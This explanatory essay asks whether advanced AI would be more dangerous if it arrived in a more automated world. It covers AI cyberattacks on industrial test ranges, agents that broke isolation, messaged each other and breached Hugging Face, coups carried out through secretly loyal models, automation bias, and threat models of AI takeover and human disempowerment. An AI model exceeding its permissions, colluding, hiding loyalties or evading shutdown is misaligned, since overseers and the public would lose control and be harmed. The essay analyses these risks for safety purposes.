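These abilities are much more useful in combination. A driverless car can go almost anywhere there is a road, but it cannot open a door or pick up a tool. A factory arm may handle parts very precisely but cannot leave its workstation. A robot that can both walk and use its hands could fetch materials, operate equipment designed for people, and repair or recharge other robots.

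Onboard computing matters because remotely controlled robots need a working connection. If an AI system on a distant server is directing 10,000 robots, their owners may be able to stop them by cutting the network. A robot with a capable AI system onboard could continue without a connection and deal with unexpected obstacles. A simple preloaded program could also run offline, but it would probably fail as soon as someone locked a door or moved the object the robot was looking for.

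| Machine | Moves freely? | Handles varied objects? | Runs capable AI onboard? | What a hijacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | No | Only within reach, with the right tool | Rarely | Stopped or spoiled production, injuries nearby |
| Robot vacuum | On one floor | No | No | Spying and nuisance |
| Driverless car | On roads | No | For driving only | Blocked roads, collisions |
| Humanoid in 2026 | Partly | Poorly | Small models only | Spying, assaults, a few simple tasks |
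| Capable general-purpose robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much of what a human accomplice could do |

No robot on sale today clearly belongs in the last row of the table. If such robots can't be built without advanced AI, then the later advanced AI arrived, the more machines there would be of the kinds in the rows above. Those machines would increase the damage a hostile system could do, but would add much less to its ability to run things afterwards.

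### Can AI models break into industrial equipment?

All of this assumes that an AI system could get into the machines. Some evidence on this comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has built simulated networks for AI models to attack. One, called Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site and its operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. AISI cautioned that Mythos's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. GPT-5.5 got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

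A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the simulated networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to them. An attacker who could keep trying unnoticed might not mind failing seven times in ten, but at a real site a failed attempt might alert someone and end the attack.

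AISI seems to have published no industrial test since then, but its newest test suggests that the office computers would now be less of an obstacle. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That network contained no industrial equipment, but intruders often reach such equipment through a company's office network.

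The test was still easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching for intruders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

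Booz Allen, an American consultancy, had AI models attack a mock factory in an isolated laboratory, using real industrial equipment and hundreds of devices. The models achieved all eight goals it had set. In one test they found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. In another, a model got from the edge of the network to the control equipment in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The models also found that one supervisory computer was already connected to fourteen devices, including every controller they had identified, so an intruder who took over that computer could reach all of them.

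Firewalls and divisions within the network slowed the models or blocked particular actions, one controller initially refused a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely, but the models often found another way. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) notes that the findings are preliminary, that Booz Allen did not name the models, and that a person had to approve every use of a security flaw and every physical action. Booz Allen also sells protection against such attacks, so an independent test would be more convincing.

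A study by Frenos, another security company, is weaker evidence. Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems, and the best three produced what it considered workable plans in about 90% of attempts. But the models only wrote plans, using information Frenos had supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that they sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. In a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026, intruders used Claude to identify a route towards the controls but failed to get into them.

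Attackers have caused physical disruption without any publicly known help from AI. Help Net Security reports that over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

The tested models are less capable than the advanced AI this argument is about, so the results probably understate how well such a system could break in. But the defences were weaker than those at a well-run site, which made breaking in easier. Models can already complete an industrial attack in simulation and move a real robot arm in a laboratory. If models keep improving, a hostile system may be limited more by what the machines can do than by the difficulty of breaking into them.

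### What flexible factories add

A hostile system that took over a fixed production line could stop it, damage it or spoil its products. In 2017 researchers from Trend Micro, a security company, and the Polytechnic University of Milan showed that an intruder could introduce small errors into an industrial robot arm's movements while the arm appeared to work normally. Such errors could make car or aircraft parts dangerous. But the line would still make only the product it was built to make.

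Computer-controlled machine tools, industrial 3D printers and easily reprogrammed robots can make different parts from different digital designs. A hostile system that controlled enough of these machines could make parts for weapons or more robots, including parts for designs that nobody has built before.

Even a flexible machine needs suitable materials and tools, and a finished product needs parts from elsewhere. In 2020 General Motors took about a month to start making ventilators at an Indiana plant that normally made electronic components. The project depended on about a thousand workers and hundreds of different parts from suppliers. A month was very fast for a carmaker, and was possible largely because people can learn a new job in days.

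Much of the flexibility in today's factories comes from their workers. If a company replaces those workers with machines that each do one job, the plant may become harder to convert to other products, and a hostile system that seized it could make fewer kinds of things. More automation would then make sabotage easier but new production harder. It would clearly make both easier only if the machines were about as adaptable as the workers they replaced.

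A robot factory would be a partial exception, since even a rigid production line there makes machines that a hostile system might use. But Fanuc's robots mostly build robotic arms for other factories, and outside suppliers still provide chips and materials.

### Automated laboratories

A hostile system trying to develop new technology would have to run experiments. Automated laboratories could help with this, although they produce only small quantities. In a "cloud laboratory", customers send instructions over the internet and automated instruments carry out the work, sometimes with staff moving samples between them. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system based on GPT-4 that planned well-known chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots.

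Coefficient Giving suggests that a system able to run biological laboratories by itself might pose a catastrophic risk, even if robots were far from able to form an army. If that is right, a few laboratories could be more dangerous than millions of factory robot arms. But Coefficient Giving treats the danger from cloud laboratories as an open question. Practical limits may reduce that danger, since a laboratory can do only what its instruments allow and many procedures still need skilled people. The staff who supply the materials may also notice an order that makes no sense.

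A flexible laboratory would help a hostile system most when the system had a rough goal but needed many trials to reach it. Instruments that run one standard test thousands of times would help much less, even in large numbers.

### Does the number of robots overstate the danger?

The main objection to this part of the argument is that most installed robots would be of little use to a hostile system. They are bolted to the floor, do one job, often have no direct internet connection, and need people to supply and repair them. Perlo and colleagues distinguish these ordinary industrial robots from newer machines that can reason and act with some autonomy. On this view, adding another five million factory arms would make advanced AI only slightly more dangerous.

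The objection is largely right about factory arms. It applies less to the machines that worry RAND, because Vermeer and colleagues based their count on mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. But their total adds together machines with very different abilities, so a small drone counts as much as a driverless lorry. Neither total measures how many robots combine mobility, dexterity and onboard computing, and that number is probably close to zero today.

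A specialised machine can still do harm within its ordinary function. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems, spoiling food and starting fires. A refrigerator can cause this damage without moving because it is connected to electricity and people depend on it. Similar damage across thousands of shops or pumping stations could be serious.

Keeping robots offline is a better protection, though an incomplete one. The 2017 study of industrial arms found only 28 robots that anyone could reach directly from the internet, when the world had nearly two million. It also found more than 80,000 industrial routers, which link factory equipment to outside networks. An intruder may reach a robot through another computer, as the models did in Booz Allen's laboratory. Companies also have good reasons to connect more machines, since a manufacturer that can monitor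 a robot remotely can often repair it sooner.

The strongest limit on a hostile system is that its machines depend on people to keep them running, but this limit takes time to have an effect. A typical humanoid runs for a few hours on a battery, and depot workers charge and maintain driverless taxis, so a hijacked fleet would become much less useful within a day or so if people refused to help. That may be enough time for a sudden attack, but lasting control would require self-sufficient AI. Refusing to help would also offer less protection if robots took over maintenance work. Vermeer and colleagues note that after a large attack there might be too few people trained to repair the damage, because robots had been doing those jobs.

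## What changes when decisions and orders pass through software instead of people?

A delegated decision is one that an organisation leaves to software with little or no human review of each case. For example, a company that lets software approve payments gives it power over the company's money until somebody revokes that power. This authority lasts longer than an intruder's control of a robot, which the intruder must first break into and which stops when its battery runs down.

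Software can take over more decisions without new machinery, so a hostile AI system that arrived later might already have the access it needed, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse its orders. Organisations might also no longer be able to function without the software they wanted to switch off.

### Powers that a system need not steal

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. Suppose a company uses one to buy supplies. The agent needs a login to the ordering system, a budget, and authority to commit the company to a contract. At first a manager approves every order. This takes time and the manager rarely finds a mistake, so the company raises the amount the agent can spend alone. After a few years, nobody looks at most orders.

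An outsider who wanted these powers would have to take over the agent or deceive it. But the company might also give them to a hostile system by accident. Companies often replace the model behind an agent with a newer one without changing the agent's logins, budget or permissions. If the newer model were a misaligned advanced AI system, it would start with all the access the company had come to trust weaker models with. Its first harmful actions might not look like a break-in, because it would be using a valid account for something close to the account's usual purpose.

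If advanced AI arrived later, organisations would have more time to extend this trust, but also more time to see agents make expensive mistakes, which might lead them to set tighter limits. American federal agencies already listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before, and said 227 of them could affect people's rights or safety. But an agency can use AI to search documents or draft letters without letting it make decisions.

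AI agents sometimes get around limits on their access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

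The agents had therefore reached an outside company and each other without permission, which is very different from controlling a bank's payments or a power grid. In another incident in 2026, AI agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Reaching a portal does not by itself give an agent control of the records or payments behind it.

Both incidents are better evidence that agents can exceed their permissions than that generous permissions are dangerous. An agent that already had a valid account on its target system would not need to break in.

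### Orders that nobody can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he announced it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the lawmakers had been able to hold the vote partly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police made little effort to carry out their orders.

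A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or do the job badly. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and they did much better when soldiers or police changed sides. Part of this link may exist because soldiers have more reason to abandon a government that is already losing.

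*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, a small group could take power and keep it without those people's consent.

They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems and insist that the systems obey him personally, even when his orders break the law.
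- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve that person's interests while it appeared to behave normally. Governments and armed forces might then adopt it without knowing. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** The few people who control the most capable systems could use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons, while everyone who might oppose them had only weaker AI.

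A coup would not require an entirely automated army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. If a small robotic force in the capital obeyed one person and nobody else could stop it, it could therefore matter more than a much larger one elsewhere.

Their argument is mainly about what happens after advanced AI arrives and can replace officials and officers. It supports the argument about later arrival only if weaker software removes some of these people first. Armed forces are already reducing the number of people involved in some decisions. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes an American army unit that used a system called Maven to find and select targets in exercises. With Maven, about 20 people could do work comparable to that of more than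 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 people can still refuse an order, but far fewer people are involved who could object or tell anyone else.

People who remain in the process may also have too little time to exercise judgement. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts had to check every target independently. If the officers' account is right, the person approving each target could hardly have checked it.

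Competition could push militaries to automate further. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. The paper suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their rivals keep people in control of their weapons, because a country might have even less reason to trust a fully autonomous system that pursues military aims without compassion than to trust a rival's officers.

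Many experts worry about concentrated power more broadly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts considered centralisation of power one of the five most severe. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy, above 10% even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures reflect opinion, and the category covers much more than coups.

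A would-be dictator who removes the people who might object to a coup also removes people who could keep watch on the AI systems. A misaligned system that had helped a small group seize power might then be able to take that power for itself. Misuse could therefore make an AI takeover easier, even if nobody involved in the coup wanted one.

Still, people do not reliably refuse harmful orders. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used an automated calculation to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. The calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, which gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied. Some staff warned their managers, but the scheme continued until 2019 and raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

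Robodebt was simple software that people had designed and defended, but it had taken over much of the checking that staff used to do in each case. Staff who saw the problem could complain about the scheme, but they could no longer prevent most of the errors by doing their old jobs properly.

### Approval without checking

Organisations often try to keep control by requiring a person to approve what the software recommends. That works only if the person would notice a bad recommendation, and experiments give reason to doubt that people would.

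In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. The instruments were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

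Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong suggestions from software, but it doesn't remove the problem. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

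People may even follow a machine they have just seen fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, then staged a fire with smoke and alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some might have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment, so they might have acted differently in a real one.

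Over-reliance on AI varies with how much people know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice. People with the least experience of AI tended to trust it slightly too little. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. After another twenty years of living with AI, more people might therefore know when to doubt it.

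These experiments lasted minutes or hours, whereas an official might use the same software for years. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explores that longer relationship in theory. An AI adviser that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning its advice, and its answers can affect how quickly the user stops. A developer might show before release that no single answer could do much harm, but that would be little evidence of how much influence the adviser could have once the user followed it automatically.

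### Could software refuse more reliably than people?

Software has advantages over people as a check on power. It can record every order, compare each one with the rules and apply the same standard at any hour, and it can't be intimidated. A bank can set its payment system to require two people's approval for every large transfer, and the requirement will hold even when a senior manager is in a hurry.

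Replacing people with AI could make an illegal order either more or less likely to succeed, depending on how often the AI refuses. Suppose that an order needs fifty people to carry it out, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all fifty comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If fifty copies of one AI model do the work instead and always respond alike, the same 5% chance of refusal means that all fifty comply 95% of the time. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders 99% of the time, the order would succeed only 1% of the time.

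The numbers are invented, real soldiers influence each other, and one refusal may not stop an order. Even so, the calculation shows why automation could make refusal much weaker or much stronger. When copies of one model replace fifty people, the result no longer depends on fifty consciences but mostly on how someone trained that model and who can change it.

So the person giving the orders must not be able to rewrite the rules the software follows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and they want outside experts to check the models for secret loyalties. These measures would do little against a president who could order a version of the model without the restrictions. They would work much better if changing the rules required the agreement of a court, a parliament or several rival officials.

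The software that checks an order also needs to be independent of the software that carries it out. If one model does both, a flaw or a secret loyalty could affect both the check and the execution. Using models from different developers reduces this danger, although models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes. Logs are useful only if someone outside the chain of command reads them and can act on them.

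Software may handle unforeseen situations badly. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and reported it as a malfunction, although he could not be sure. A system that followed the procedure exactly would have passed the warning on. A better system might also have treated the warning as doubtful, but someone would have had to design it to check for instrument errors and trust it to make that judgment.

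The case for software is therefore strongest for familiar decisions with clear rules, such as payments, and for preventing misuse by people who cannot alter those rules. It is weaker when the danger comes from misalignment, because people would then be relying on the judgement of a system that might itself be hostile. Simple limits can still help in that case, such as a spending cap enforced by a separate program, which limits both a misaligned agent and a dishonest employee as long as neither can gain access to that program.

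### When switching it off costs too much

Dependence on software makes a hostile system harder to shut down, and it builds up in ordinary ways. The staff who used to do the work retire or move to other jobs. The organisation stops training replacements, throws away the paper forms and promises its customers a speed that only software can deliver. It can still switch the software off, but then the work stops too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "enfeeblement" for the more general problem of people coming to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves.

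A study of Polish doctors suggests that skills can fade within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres that had recently introduced AI to help find bowel growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations but did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

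When many organisations depend on the same software, a single fault can disrupt many of them at once. CrowdStrike makes security software that has deep access to its customers' computers so that it can detect intruders. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed, according to Microsoft.

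This was less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of those affected belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the effects reached people who had never heard of CrowdStrike. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

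The failure involved no attacker or AI agent, so it is evidence only that one trusted supplier can stop many organisations at once, and that manual procedures are valuable. Some airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and doctors' surgeries went back to paper. Organisations that no longer had staff who could do this would have stopped work completely.

Dependence could also protect a hostile system that people had begun to suspect. Suppose that p is the probability they give to its being hostile, L is the loss they expect if it is hostile and they leave it running, and C is the cost of switching it off. If they simply weigh the expected losses, they should switch it off when

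p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L.

If L is 100 and C is 1, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough to justify a shutdown. If years of dependence have raised C to 20, people need to be more than 20% sure. They would then leave the system running even if they were quite suspicious of it. Keeping trained staff and a working manual procedure lowers C, which is useful even if nobody ever has to run the whole service by hand.

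### Can people lose control without anyone taking it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar argument to whole societies. People influence companies and governments openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because these institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, work and military service has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

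If AI does the work, generates the profits that most tax revenue comes from, and staffs the security forces, a government has much less reason to care what its citizens want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public. The comparison supports the argument only partly. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil.

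Competition makes the change hard to resist, since companies and countries that insist on human control may lose to those that do not. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also makes this argument. The argument is based on incentives and historical comparisons, not on a measurement of how much influence people have already lost.

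Davidson makes the strongest published criticism in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that most people could lose power when their labour is no longer needed, but doubts that everyone would. He argues that people would still own companies, land and AI systems, so the income from AI would go to the owners unless AI systems were allowed to keep it. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to agree on how to prevent it.

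He therefore expects instead that either a small group of people will gain extreme power or misaligned AI will take over. He guesses that each of these is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering all humans. He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because aligned AI might make better decisions for people than they would make for themselves. And if the process really is gradual, people should be able to understand it and respond while it is happening.

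Defenders of the gradual account reply that people can keep formal power while losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. Critics answer that kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and several revolutions, not through gradual drift. Defenders also point out that living on investments is riskier than living on wages, because people who can still find work can replace lost savings, while people whose labour has no value depend entirely on the state to protect their property.

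In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the pressures that would strengthen the trend but leave out those that would slow it, such as political movements, conflict and changes in how people see AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and resist, but predicts that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Jedlička is probably right that the path would be less smooth than these scenarios suggest. However, his argument does not show that resistance would succeed, and he thinks the conflicts could themselves be very disruptive.

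*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also develops the possibility that people could keep what they care about without making every decision or even controlling AI directly. Airline passengers, for example, do not fly the plane but still reach the city they chose. It is harder to say what would make such an arrangement last. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), people keep their bargaining power only while AI's dependence on them and what it would lose in a conflict together exceed the share of resources that people need. After that, laws could protect people only if those laws still bound AI systems that no longer needed to cooperate.

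A single system could also weaken human control, even without competition or a hostile aim. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human intervention is a disadvantage to an AI system whatever its goal, because people may stop it from doing what it judges best. Even a system designed to look after people's welfare could therefore have reason to make their authority less effective in practice while leaving it formally in place.

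Most of this assumes that advanced AI has already arrived. The changes that could happen during a delay are more modest. Organisations could lose skills, officials could approve recommendations without reading them, and small teams could do work that once needed thousands of people.

Davidson's criticism is only partly reassuring about those changes. If a few dozen people made the important decisions with the help of AI advisers, drift alone would not have disempowered humanity as a whole, but a hostile system would have far fewer people to deceive. Those few people could also agree on a shutdown faster than a large bureaucracy could, if they found out in time and could manage without the software.

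## Does advanced AI need this automation, or could it manage without it?

AI systems depend on people. Data centres need electricity from power stations that people fuel and repair, and chips from factories that would soon stop without workers. The argument that AI would be more dangerous if it arrived later, in a more automated world, assumes that this dependence would hold a hostile system back until there were enough machines to do the work. But a very capable system might hire people, convert existing factories or design the machines it lacked. It would then gain little from robots that companies had already installed.

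### What AI systems still need from people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term she finds too vague to forecast. AI systems would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely with the remaining chips, robots, factories and power stations.

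Even staying switched on would be hard for AI systems, because robots would have to maintain the power grid and the data centres, and eventually replace them. The AI systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same chips. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them, and put up new buildings and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

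Cotra thinks AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves as well. This reasoning applies only to systems that must survive to get what they want, and not to a person who uses AI to kill as many people as possible. Cotra writes in the full post, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it before they were self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work. They could also manipulate or force people into building what they still lacked.

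In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, Cotra guesses that this work takes tens of millions of people today. Lee does not dispute it. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number as it falls. A system that needed a million workers would need the cooperation of something like a small country, while one that needed only a thousand might manage with a few people it had coerced and a few who had willingly changed sides.

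Cotra's milestone depends on both what AI can do and what companies install. An AI system might be able to run a power station through robots while people still did the job. If those people died, it might not be able to build the robots before the power failed, though Cotra allows that it could find a creative way round the problem. The argument about later arrival concerns this gap between what a system could do and what it has the equipment to do.

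Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough, since AI companies and chipmakers would be racing to cut costs and speed up. If the necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, she expects that earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the industry and the newest ones will fit in quickly. Her view is close to the first two premises of the argument about later arrival, although she isn't discussing whether a delay would be good or bad.

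### Ten years or fifty

In the debate, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of the difference comes from what they expect of robots. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years but too few robot bodies to use it.

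Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, whereas a robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up. Cotra thinks control is a bigger problem than hardware, as it was for self-driving cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. If a skilled person can do that much with a crude tool, a skilled AI system probably could too. Lee partly concedes this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

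Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. A human body heals its own small injuries and can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. His example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university six years earlier, they already worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits are to blame. Better AI could make a robot less clumsy, but it would not stop a motor from wearing out, at least until AI had designed a better motor and somebody had built it.

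Building enough robots would also take time. Lee expects that once somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, it will take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, durable ones. When Cotra asks whether he would trust a steady trend if production were doubling every year, Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once output is growing, but says that nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough.

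Makers shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025. If production doubled every year after that, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2037. Meeting Cotra's ten-year timeline would therefore require faster growth (which humanoids have had recently, from a tiny base), fewer robots, or a large contribution from other kinds of machine.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that AI companies could train systems on exactly this work, since more chip production would be very profitable, and that later systems may learn new tasks quickly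 by reading, experimenting and doing badly at first. Lee isn't sure that automation would raise chip output much, because he assumes chip factories have already automated most routine tasks.

Lee's most important objection is that a robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person nearby for the rest. Somebody must be at a mine in Chile when its machinery jams, and somebody else must climb a telephone pole or pull fibre through a crawl space. Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions. He also expects companies to keep choosing a cheap specialised machine with a human helper over a humanoid that does everything.

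This is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon survive without people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take over. Lee himself thinks that a decade or more before robots can replace people, it could become possible for an AI system to make all of a society's important decisions and for people wearing cameras and earpieces to carry them out. He hopes people would refuse to live that way.

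The third premise looks stronger if Lee is right about robots. On his forecast, AI could be intelligent enough to run an industrial economy decades before there are enough robots to do the physical work. During that time, every useful machine already in place would help a hostile system. On Cotra's forecast, the robot shortage might last only a couple of years.

### Three thresholds for production without people

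Another post in Planned Obsolescence sets three thresholds on the path to independence, each defined by what would happen if people stopped working in some part of the economy. At the first, which Cotra calls "adequacy", output would not fall to zero, even if the machines did the work badly. Farming has not reached it, because combine harvesters do not run farms by themselves. Without people, farm output would fall to zero, just as it would have a thousand years ago. At "parity", losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because they had become a hindrance.

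Let P be the share of output that would disappear without people, and A the share that would disappear without AI. Then:

- adequacy means P < 100%;
- parity means A > P;
- supremacy means P < 0.

P and A need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Modern farms might lose well over 90% of their yield without machines, and would lose all of it without people.

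Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, chip factories, power stations and equipment. She thinks research will cross them first, reaching adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Production adequacy would then mostly require putting AI into enough workplaces and building enough machines for it to operate. She thinks that by the time production reached supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

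Machines installed during a delay would bring production closer to adequacy before advanced AI arrived. But people would keep some bargaining power after production crossed that threshold. If AI systems could produce only 1% of normal output by themselves, a hostile system would still have a strong reason to keep people alive and working. That reason would weaken gradually as production moved towards supremacy.

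### Hiring people instead of building robots

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks superintelligence would rely on human workers at first. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a scenario in which a company pays millions of people to build factories in special economic zones, where governments relax the usual rules. The workers would not need to know anything about construction, because a superintelligent system would watch through their phones, tell them where each part goes and correct every mistake.

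Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to work out how much this could achieve in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Workers closer to the best in their trade | about 2× |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× |
| People moving from office work to manual work | about 2× |
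| Total | about 10× |

The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this tenfold increase could come within a few years. It would need no new robots, only AI that could plan and instruct well. If that is right, a hostile system in today's barely automated world would have access to far more physical labour than the number of robots suggests.

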